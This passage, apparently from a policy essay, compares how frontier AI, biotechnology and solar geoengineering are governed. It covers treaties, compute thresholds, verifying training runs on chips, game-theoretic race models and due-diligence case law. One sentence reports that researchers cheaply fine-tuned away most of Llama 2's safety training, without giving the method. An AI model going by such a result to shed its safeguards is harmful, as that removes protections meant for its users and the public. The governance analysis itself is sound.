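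In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and basing decisions about safeguards on other evidence. The Cartagena procedure similarly uses a definition to pick out the organisms that need attention and a risk assessment to judge their danger. But a filter works only if it catches the models that need examination. To catch the efficient models in the table above, the EU would have to lower its threshold considerably and pay for many more tests.

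A rule can also depend on an activity's likely effect or purpose. CBD decision X/33 covers geoengineering that "may affect biodiversity", but Rabitz and colleagues point out that it contains no criteria for how large the effect must be. The wording will not go out of date, but two officials could disagree about whether it covers a particular balloon launch.

| Trigger | Example | Can outsiders check it in time? | How well it lasts |
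|---|---|---|---|
| Method | LMO definition | Often not from the product alone | New methods blur it |
| Compute | EU AI Act | Yes, for large runs on known chips | Loosens as training improves |
| Tested ability | Anthropic's safety levels | Only after some training, and with the developer's help | Well, if the tests keep up |
| Size of company | Cali Fund | Yes, from its accounts | Well, but it misses small firms |
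| Likely effect | CBD decision X/33 | Only by forecasting | Well, but nobody has set the level |
| Purpose | Biological Weapons Convention | Rarely | Well |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons without listing them. Its members, now nearly every state, may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. The ban also covers organisms that nobody had imagined when the treaty was signed in 1972. In August 2026, the chair of the current negotiations warned that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature. The treaty already applied to such viruses without amendment.

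NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) concludes that this definition needs no change. It says the treaty's critical weakness is that malicious intent is hard to prove, and that the treaty lacks verification as a result. Equipment is weak evidence of intent. CEPA notes that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, because a tank that ferments beer can also grow bacteria.

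The Soviet Union showed how much a member could hide. It was one of the treaty's three official custodians, yet soon after signing it began to expand its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Foreign governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak.

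In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The negotiations then stopped. The same two objections recur in almost every discussion of inspecting AI developers.

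The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group that decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft text. The group will hold its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and report to a review conference in 2027.

Even complete success would not create inspectors, because the draft would only set up another group to discuss verification. In August, delegates still disagreed about whether the arrangements it considers could be legally binding, a phrase the United States questioned. Russia says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification, and Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* (2026) reports Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeating that position. But CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that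 had objected in recent sessions. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December the process "risks imploding".

In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). American officials discussed the idea at a meeting in Geneva that December, and CBW Events (2025) found many aspects of it unresolved. Software might spot odd patterns in purchases or scientific publications, but it would still have to infer what a laboratory intended. A government accused on the basis of a rival's AI system would also have an easy reason to reject the accusation.

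CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people feared. But these weapons are also unreliable in battle, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. A purpose-based rule for AI, such as a ban on developing models to attack power grids, would probably last as well as the convention has. Compliance would be at least as hard to check, though, because attacking a grid and repairing one take the same skills.

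### What can outsiders see?

Solar geoengineering is much easier to detect at the scale that matters. The fleet whose cost Smith and Wagner estimated would fly about 4,000 missions in its first year and more than 60,000 in its fifteenth. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* predicts that a large deployment would involve observable infrastructure and detectable changes to the planet. Satellites already track volcanic plumes much smaller than such a fleet's yearly output. By 2024, American government scientists were launching balloons from several sites to measure normal particle levels in the stratosphere, partly so they could recognise an unannounced release.

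Small tests can go unnoticed. In September 2022 the British researcher Andrew Lockley sent up a balloon that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide, and the public learned of it the following March from *MIT Technology Review*. The first launches by Make Sunsets also became known through people rather than instruments. This would make a complete ban on outdoor experiments hard to enforce, but a release too small to detect is also far too small to change the climate.

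Measuring a release well enough to argue about it is harder than noticing it. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) argues that scientists still need to build the tools that any decision would rely on, and that engineered particles could help. Co-author Amyad Spector co-founded Stardust Solutions, which is developing such particles. The measurement gap is still real, and independent scientists could fill it without buying Stardust's product.

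Training the largest AI models is hard to hide, as flying a geoengineering fleet would be, but what happens afterwards is harder to detect, like work in a biological laboratory. A big data centre needs substations, cooling equipment and construction permits. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used satellite images and public records to publish estimates of the power capacity of the largest data centres. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

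Once a model's weights exist, harm no longer depends on large-scale computing. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues used a single chip and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The Commission's guidelines count a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That threshold may be sensible for ordinary businesses, but malicious modifications can require many thousands of times less compute.

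Open-weight models also limit how long monitoring large data centres is useful. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Earlier that year it found that models small enough to run on a good home computer caught up with the frontier within a year. Both estimates rest on public tests, which some developers train for, so the real gap in difficult work may be wider. They are also averages, and the gap could change quickly if the companies that publish leading open-weight models stopped doing so. But if the lag is close to three months, a government that learns about a dangerous ability from a monitored training run has a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

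Training may become less visible too. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents linked by the internet. The training used 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the standard estimate, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a frontier model, where slow connections between sites are a serious handicap.

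### Checking how a data centre is used

Inspectors would therefore have to learn what the chips are doing without learning the developer's secrets. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from this fingerprint. The developer keeps a log of its training runs, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show which run each fingerprint came from. They then repeat short stretches of those runs in a facility both sides trust, and check that the declared data and code produce each copy from the one before.

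Random sampling reduces the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of missing the run is roughly (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% of the chips involved and 300 checked, that is about 5%. The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips and that inspectors know about all of them. If a country keeps chips in a secret warehouse, sampling elsewhere will not find them.

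*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, intended to avoid reliance on any single method. The layers are security features built into the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules for work on thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the tools do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that checking several important kinds of agreement looks feasible, given substantial preparation.

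These analyses cover what engineers could build, and no two rival states have tried any of it on each other. The layers that rely on people may deserve more attention, because a defector exposed Biopreparat when the treaty's procedures had not. A large training run needs hundreds of staff, many of whom could find work elsewhere. But a government that can keep weapons scientists quiet for fifteen years can probably keep programmers quiet too.

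The methods also work less well for monitoring how a model is used than how it is trained. Inspectors could check that a data centre runs only approved models, for instance by regenerating a random sample of its answers. They could not easily judge whether those answers helped a chemist or someone planning a poisoning without reading customers' messages, which companies and their users would resist. They also cannot inspect copies of a model on private computers.

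### What a trial between states would settle

A trial could settle whether verification works between rivals, at least for declared sites, which further papers will not do. Two rival governments would each nominate one data centre of a few thousand chips and admit inspectors from the other. Over twenty weeks, the host would run a forbidden training job in ten of them, chosen by lot, and try to hide it. The inspectors would have to identify those weeks. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the results would show how much the monitoring adds and how often it raises false alarms. Meanwhile, a separate team would try to extract the host's secrets from everything the inspectors had seen, to test the objection that inspections reveal too much.

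States have run such exercises before, with mixed results. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of a dismantled nuclear warhead, and they later developed a detector that keeps the warhead's design secret by showing inspectors only a green or red light. The exercise was useful, but the two countries are allies. The United States, Britain and Russia attempted something harder after Yeltsin's admission, when they agreed in 1992 to visit one another's biological sites. Russian officials toured plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and Western teams visited civilian institutes in Russia. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on access to military sites.

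The United States and China could attach a small trial to the dialogue they opened in 2026, perhaps after each had practised with a friendly government. The trial would not show whether either country could find a data centre the other had not declared, but an intelligence agency could test that at home by trying to locate a cluster hidden by another part of its own government. The trial would also not help with copied weights. The most informative figure for that problem is how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. If the lag grew to several years, monitoring large data centres would give governments real control over new abilities for most of that time. If it stays at a few months, a treaty that relies on such monitoring would need a separate rule about publication.

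## Do states and companies have reason to hold back?

Inspectors can deter a government or company only if it would lose more by getting caught than it would gain by breaking the rule. These incentives differ greatly among the three technologies. One state could cool the whole planet for a few billion dollars a year, even if other states objected. A seed company earns little from a modified crop until buyers agree to take the harvest. An AI developer may hurry mainly because it expects a rival to hurry. A rule designed for one of these situations may have no effect in another.

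### The free-driver problem

Countries cut carbon emissions too little because each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, which economists call free-riding. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, the Harvard economist Weitzman (2015) explained that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that a state could do it alone, and everyone else would have to live with the result. Weitzman called such a state a "free driver" and cited an estimate of about $8 billion a year for offsetting the warming expected this century.

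Suppose three states have equal populations, and A wants to cool the Earth by 0.2 degrees, B by 0.5 and C by 1.0. If A and B release enough particles for 0.5 degrees, C adds the rest. Neither A nor B can remove particles, so the state that wants the most cooling sets the level for all three, at 1.0 degree.

To judge the outcome, Weitzman assumed that every degree of unwanted cooling costs a citizen λ and every degree of missing cooling costs 1 − λ. He suggested λ = 3/4, which makes too much cooling three times as bad as too little, and admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. For the three states, it gives these losses:

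| Cooling (degrees) | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.975 |

C's choice is the worst of the four, and more than twice as bad as no cooling. That ranking depends on the numbers, and Weitzman noted that the free driver's level could sometimes be better than no cooling.

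His remedy is to require three-quarters of the votes to raise the level of cooling but only a quarter to lower it. All three states would approve an increase from zero to 0.2 degrees. B and C would then want more, but they have only two-thirds of the votes, so cooling would stay at 0.2 degrees, where the total loss is smallest. Under simple majority rule, they would have raised it to 0.5.

A vote that requires the share λ leads to the smallest loss because it approves more cooling only when the increase reduces the overall loss. Let *s* be the share of people who want more cooling than they have. A small increase reduces the loss of each of them by 1 − λ and raises everyone else's by λ. The net gain is (1 − λ)*s* − λ(1 − *s*) = *s* − λ, so more cooling is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than λ.

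Weitzman conceded that the proposal was "almost surely" naive. He suggested weighting votes by population, which would let China and India together block any increase, while the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, could not block anything alone. A quarter of the votes could also end a programme so abruptly that the suppressed warming returned. A vote restrains C only if somebody can stop C from flying, and although the assembly would have an executive arm to impose penalties, Weitzman did not explain why powerful states would obey it.

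Power also limits who can be a free driver. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official quoted in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026), thinks the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". If she is right, a medium-sized country that could afford the aircraft would still need at least their silent consent. The free-driver model would then fit the two great powers better than dozens of smaller states.

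Counter-measures would change the result more drastically. State A might release a short-lived greenhouse gas to cancel the cooling it did not want. Weitzman assumed this would be difficult. If it were as cheap as cooling, he thought the outcome would be anarchy, because A would cancel any cooling beyond 0.2 degrees, C would release more particles, and neither would have reason to stop. Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz modelled this situation in 2019 and found that it could end in escalation, a joint moratorium or an agreed level of cooling, depending on how far apart the countries' preferences were. The ability to counteract cooling would therefore remove the free driver's advantage, but it would not guarantee a better outcome.

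### Exporters and importers of crops

Importing countries can refuse shipments, which gives them a power over crop developers that A and B lack over C. The negotiations on the Cartagena Protocol divided largely between exporters and importers. The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay (the Miami Group) wanted to keep trade in modified crops moving, while most developing countries wanted a right to refuse imports. Talks collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999 and succeeded in Montreal in January 2000, after the importers had won advance consent for seed and the exporters had won much lighter rules for grain.

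Exporters lose money when a country refuses their crops, so developers often hold back without any order from their own governments. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat after North American farmers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan might reject their whole crop. But Syngenta, a Swiss company, sold American farmers a maize variety called Viptera before China had approved it. China began turning back American maize in November 2013, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain companies.

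Some importers fear ecological harm, some want to protect their own farmers, and some worry about their own exports. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared health risks and lost sales to Europe. Using a right of refusal may cause far more hardship in poorer countries than in rich ones.

The European Union has similar power over AI developers because they want to sell to its customers. Most countries have much less, because their people want access to the leading models more than the developers want their business. A consent rule would help these countries mainly if they acted together.

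### A race between two developers

The AI problem differs from those of biotechnology and solar geoengineering because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a simple model, two developers or two governments can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back until their safeguards are ready. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 for taking the lead and the other gets 1.

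Racing is then the best choice for each side, whatever the other does. A side that races earns 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the agreement has inspectors, they discover a secret race in time with probability *p*. The other side then races too, and both end up with 2 points. A side that cheats can therefore expect 4 − 2*p* points, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement when *p* is greater than one half. The other side can expect 1 + *p*.

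Fear of a catastrophe can also change whether a developer races. Suppose a race between two developers causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, a developer racing alone takes more care and halves that risk, and a catastrophe takes 10 points from each side. A lone racer then expects 4 − 5*q* points, the rival that holds back expects 1 − 5*q*, and two racers expect 2 − 10*q* each. If *q* is above 20%, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

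| Situation | Both hold back | Only one races (racer, other) | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection or fear | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Both race |
| 80% chance of catching a cheat in time | 3, 3 | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| Both believe *q* is 30% | 3, 3 | 2.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 | Both hold back |

Inspection removes the reward for cheating but does not make either side hold back first. If each still expects the other to race, racing remains the safer choice, at 2 points against 1.8 for holding back. A treaty can help by making both sides start holding back on the same day.

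Fear prevents a race only if both sides share it. If one side puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%, the worried side holds back and the confident one races, for an expected payoff of 3.75 points. Exchanges of testing methods, which the United States and China have discussed in their new dialogue, could therefore matter even without any promise of restraint, because they might bring the two estimates closer. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that one racer is less dangerous than two. If one reckless developer is as dangerous as two, a side that holds back while its rival races gives up the lead and gains no safety, so fear alone will not stop a race that has begun.

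Inspectors should also be careful about what they reveal. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that could neglect safety to finish first. They found that the danger could rise when teams knew more about one another's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. An inspectorate that confirmed compliance without disclosing progress would avoid some of this danger.

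The points are assumptions, and the model overstates the incentive to race if coming second does little harm. Companies that trail the leader by a few months still win customers. But a government that expects the leader to gain a lasting military advantage will see payoffs close to those in the first row.

A free driver and a racer need different treatment. C, the free driver, wants its degree of cooling even if nobody else releases anything, so assurances about other states' plans will not persuade it to hold back. Somebody must outvote, compensate or stop it. A racer may hold back willingly once it is confident that its rival will too.

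### The London war game

Geoengineering could also become a race if governments came to value leading in the technology more than the cooling. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic edge in this field. Players in a war game in London also sought such an edge.

In September 2026 a few dozen scientists, military officers, former officials and specialists in international relations met at Queen Mary University of London for a war game on solar geoengineering, organised by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds. TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* ("Solar geoengineering: a war game in London ends badly") describes it in detail. The players, none of whom knew all the facts, represented governments, climate charities, Indigenous groups and technology companies on an emergency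 UN committee, which met in three rounds set in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028.

The American and Chinese players announced in the first round that they would sign nothing that limited research in their national interest or let the other country get ahead. Jeffrey Nielsen, a US Army officer playing a national security official, thought the only thing worse than no agreement was one that favoured China. The organisers then gave the Russian players a fake intelligence report about an aircraft near the Bering Strait, supposedly part of an American programme.

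The Americans called the report disinformation and began to suspect China, which had asked for a clause against retroactive sanctions and had offered to exchange technology with the SpaceX player. That player told the Americans about the offer, and they demanded an international investigation. More accusations followed, and delegations walked out. Nielsen considered the result a great victory, while the Canadian delegate considered it a humiliation. Young later explained that China had not been running any experiment in the game's scenario.

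The later rounds went no better. News of climate disasters had little effect on the players, according to *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), a Polish article on Chip.pl that credits *Wired*. Delegations often ignored the scientific advice, and a fictional charity with fossil-fuel money obstructed cooperation while claiming to support independent research. The final round also ended without an agreement. The article describes only failed talks, although its headline says the simulation led to war.

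The London game is weak evidence about how likely real talks are to fail. The organisers planted the false report and the obstructive charity, and players lose nothing by walking out. Chip.pl reports that the organisers do not regard the game as a prediction. Real rivals have also reached agreements despite deep mistrust, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The game is more useful for showing how a negotiation can break down. The Americans and Chinese were arguing about who might be ahead, and reliable monitoring could have cleared up the central suspicion. Weitzman's vote would not have helped them, because they were not arguing about whether to cool the Earth by 0.2 degrees or 1.0.

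*Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) reaches a similar view by another method. It draws on more than 250 people to develop four scenarios for 2036, and concludes that politics may drive decisions more than climate science. It recommends independent monitoring, which it considers useful to countries on every side of the debate. The two exercises are not fully independent. Young leads the British academics who work with the Centre on the project behind the scenarios, and ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, budgeted about £460,000 for her part of it.

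### Stardust's plan to sell cooling

Private companies add a profit motive, since their investors make money only if somebody uses the technology. Stardust Solutions is by far the largest such company. Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, two physicists who had worked for the Israeli government, founded it in 2023. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, it had raised $75 million by late 2025, including a $60 million round announced that October, and had become the largest recipient of money in a field that non-profits and public bodies otherwise dominate.

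Stardust wants to sell governments a complete system for making, spraying and tracking its reflective particle. For a long time, scientists had to sign confidentiality agreements to study the technology. In May 2026 the company revealed that the particles were amorphous silica, half a thousandth of a millimetre across, and that a second version was built around calcium carbonate. It posted six papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Stardust estimates that about a million tonnes a year would cool the Earth by roughly half a degree for about $10 billion, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026), a Brazilian article based on CNN's reporting.

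A 2023 Stardust investor presentation projected full deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of around $1.5 billion a year, though Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects the company's thinking. Finn Murphy, whose fund put more than $1 million into Stardust, told Hiar (2025, *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*) that the company could be worth tens of billions of dollars. He added that it would be better if the world never needed it and the investors lost everything.

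Meyer (2025) reports in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that Yedvab has promised not to deploy the system until governments authorise it. Yedvab gives up little by promising this, because only a government is likely to spend $10 billion a year on cooling the planet. The promise still distinguishes Stardust from Make Sunsets, which did not wait for permission. Stardust also lobbies for regulation. It has an interest in this because legal uncertainty keeps many investors away, but since it needs rules in order to sell, it will prefer rules that allow sales.

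Critics doubt that a company in this position can judge its own product fairly. David Keith of the University of Chicago, who worked on the SCoPEx experiment, says Stardust greatly exaggerates its confidence that its particles are less risky than sulphur. He also thinks secrecy and profit conflict with the openness such research needs. Raymond Pierrehumbert, an Oxford physicist, objects to letting investors' need for returns influence a decision about the whole planet. Shuchi Talati criticizes the company for setting its own principles and then praising itself for following them.

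Stardust's best argument is that governments will not consider the technology unless someone has made it safe and practical, and that they have mostly not funded that work. This justifies private engineering better than private evaluation, which independent laboratories could do with public money. A more lasting conflict of interest would begin after a sale, because a supplier paid by the year would lose its income when a government wound the programme down, and so would have a strong financial reason to argue for continuing it.

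The other commercial model, selling cooling credits, barely supports a company. Make Sunsets earned $10,328 in November 2026 and had about $527,000 left in the bank, according to its own unaudited figures in Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). It gains only a few dozen new customers a month, so a government that closed it down would upset few people.

### Does AI's value rule out restraint?

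By December 2025, more than 50 investors and public agencies had put about $115.8 million into nine start-ups whose technology could limit sunlight, according to Hiar's count of all funding since the companies were founded. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is more than 6,000 times the start-ups' total funding.

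The comparison is rough because the smaller figure appears to include Reflect Orbital, which has raised $28.7 million mainly to sell reflected sunlight at night, and the larger one covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Investment in a single AI company is a closer comparison. OpenAI raised $62.5 billion in 2025, about 540 times as much as all nine start-ups had ever raised.

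Some people conclude that nobody can restrain an industry this large. Its spending creates opponents of any limit, including shareholders, chip makers, construction workers and governments that count on the growth. It also makes delay expensive, because AI chips go out of date within a few years even if nobody uses them.

But governments do sometimes put security ahead of sales. In April 2025 the United States restricted exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. Under commercial pressure, the administration had agreed by August to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. The restriction was also politically easy because it targeted a rival. The developers' own pauses in 2026 are better evidence that companies can forgo some income for safety, though those pauses lasted weeks or months.

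Others are more hopeful because few companies can train a frontier model. Inspectors can visit these firms, which have known offices and enormous data centres, far more easily than every fertility clinic or everyone who owns a weather balloon. Each large firm also has a lot to lose from a fine or a ban.

The history of tobacco supports both views. A few rich companies fought regulation for decades and concealed what they knew about the dangers of smoking. In 1998 the four largest American manufacturers signed a settlement with 46 states that restricted their advertising and required them to pay roughly $206 billion over 25 years. The companies' wealth had made the rules hard to impose, but the settlement was fairly easy to apply because there were so few of them.

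The makers of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped resisting limits much sooner. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could see a market for substitutes. AI developers have no safe substitute for a more powerful model, but a company that postpones its next large training run can use the same chips to serve customers with its existing models and keep earning from them. A limit on new training would therefore cost developers much less than a limit on use, at least until customers began to expect something better.

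Such a limit would have to cover more companies over time, because better training methods keep lowering the cost of matching a given model. Governments can benefit from the small number of developers now, but they cannot count on it staying small. It also helps only if the United States and China both act, because each will hesitate to bind its own companies while it believes the other's are racing.

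## Does general international law already require restraint?

If a duty already bound every state, other governments could hold the United States and China to it without either signing a new agreement. The obvious candidate is due diligence, the customary duty to take reasonable care towards other states. Courts have developed it in cases about fumes, naval mines, rivers and greenhouse gases, but no international court has yet applied it to solar geoengineering, gene drives or AI.

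### The rule against harming other states

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* case held in 1941 that a state may not permit fumes from its territory to injure another's, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions. The principle fits geoengineering well because many designs for stratospheric aerosol injection would use the same gas. But a state harmed by geoengineering would find the standard of proof harder to meet than the United States did, which could point to one plant near the border.

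The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 concerned mines rather than pollution. Two British warships had struck them in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because its government must have known about them and had warned nobody. The judges said a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This version of the rule is more promising for AI, but it depends on what the government knew.

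In 2001 the International Law Commission tried to codify states' duty to prevent environmental harm across borders. Its draft articles, which states have never turned into a treaty, apply to "significant" harm. This is a fairly low threshold, since the harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles cover activities that will probably cause significant harm and those with a small chance of causing a disaster. Many people see gene drives and frontier AI as belonging to the second group.

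A government meets the duty by adopting suitable rules, enforcing them and supervising private operators. Courts expect more care from states with more money and expertise, and more care as the danger grows. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that precautions that were once sufficient may become inadequate as knowledge improves, which could happen within months for AI.

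### The duty to assess

Due diligence also has a procedural side, which Argentina tested when it sued Uruguay over two pulp mills on the river between them. Uruguay had authorised the mills in 2003 and 2005 without first informing the joint river commission, as a 1975 treaty required. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, reports that the judges found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. They found by 11 votes to 3 that it had not broken its substantive duties, because Argentina had not proved a lack of diligence or any harm to the river. Argentina had asked the court to order the dismantling of the one mill in operation and to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming, but its only remedy was the court's declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly.

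Most of those procedural duties came from the river treaty and bind only the two countries. The judgment matters more widely because it also found, as the Climate Litigation Database records, that general international law requires a state to assess an industrial project beforehand if the project may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Owen McIntyre adds in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* that the court linked notifying other states to the customary duty to prevent harm. But the judges left the content of the assessment to each state's own law.

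In 2015 the ICJ applied the duty to assess in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica had built a road of about 160 kilometres, much of it beside Nicaragua's San Juan River, without studying how the loosened soil might affect the water. The court said that before starting a project, a state must check whether it risks significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify the neighbour and consult in good faith about reducing it. The court found that Costa Rica had broken the duty to assess, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm because the road added at most about 2% to the river's sediment. It also found that Nicaragua's own dredging needed no assessment because it did not risk significant harm abroad.

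These steps give the exposed state information and a hearing but no veto. They would almost certainly apply to a large release of aerosols, or to a gene drive in an insect that crosses borders, because both would deliberately change an environment that other states share. If they also applied to frontier AI, the United States would have to ask before a risky training run or release whether it could significantly harm people abroad. If so, the United States would have to assess the risk and notify and consult the exposed states. It might still accept a company's own safety report as the assessment, because general law specifies little about what an assessment must contain.

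### The 2025 climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the ICJ issued an advisory opinion answering the UN General Assembly's questions about states' duties over climate change. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ climate-related obligations* explains that advisory opinions do not bind states but carry great persuasive authority, and that all fifteen judges supported this one. The American Society of International Law counts it as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history.

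The International Court of Justice confirmed that every state has a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, including harm to the climate system. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the court rejected some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties alone define their obligations. A state that leaves the Paris Agreement therefore still has duties under customary law. Those duties include regulating private companies, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*. A government that fails to regulate them is responsible for that failure, even though the companies produce the emissions.

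Some of this would carry over to AI fairly easily, but a court dealing with AI would lack the agreed science that this court had. The judges relied mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which all the participants in the case accepted as the best available science. Governments have no comparable account of the risks from frontier models, though the UN's new scientific panel may eventually provide one.

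The opinion dealt with greenhouse gases and does not settle the status of solar geoengineering. Other law covers some of its effects. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025) dispute the common claim that solar geoengineering falls into a legal gap, and identify existing institutions that address its possible harms, such as the ozone treaties for damage to the ozone layer. One specialist, responding to the opinion for SRM360, thought existing law was hostile to using one interference with the climate to offset a worse one, and that both treaties and state practice would have to change before the law could accommodate geoengineering.

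The duty to prevent harm might even support using solar geoengineering. *Regulating the Unthinkable* (Alemanno and Sugiyama, 2026) summarises Katalin Sulyok's analysis of three situations: a deployment harms other states, research harms them, or a refusal to deploy leaves them exposed to warming. The third could in theory support geoengineering, but a duty to deploy would be difficult to establish while states can still prevent warming by cutting emissions.

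### Does precaution mean non-use?

The principle of prevention covers known risks, while the precautionary principle covers uncertain ones. The Cartagena Protocol applies the precautionary principle to imports of modified organisms. Lawyers disagree about what that principle requires for solar geoengineering.

In November 2026 a group of legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam concluded in the journal *Earth System Governance* that precaution requires states to commit themselves not to develop solar geoengineering. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Precaution is part of due diligence, and it ordinarily holds back an activity until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. Nobody can safely obtain that evidence for solar geoengineering, because any programme large enough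 to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to study. States should therefore rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but leave climate and atmospheric research unrestricted.

Rough arithmetic supports the claim about evidence. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, describes intermediate experiments that would release up to 1,000 tonnes of material. Stardust estimates that a million tonnes a year would cool the Earth by half a degree. If cooling is proportional to the amount released, 1,000 tonnes would cool it by 0.0005 degrees, far less than the natural variation from one year to the next, so such a test could not show what a deployment would do to the monsoon.

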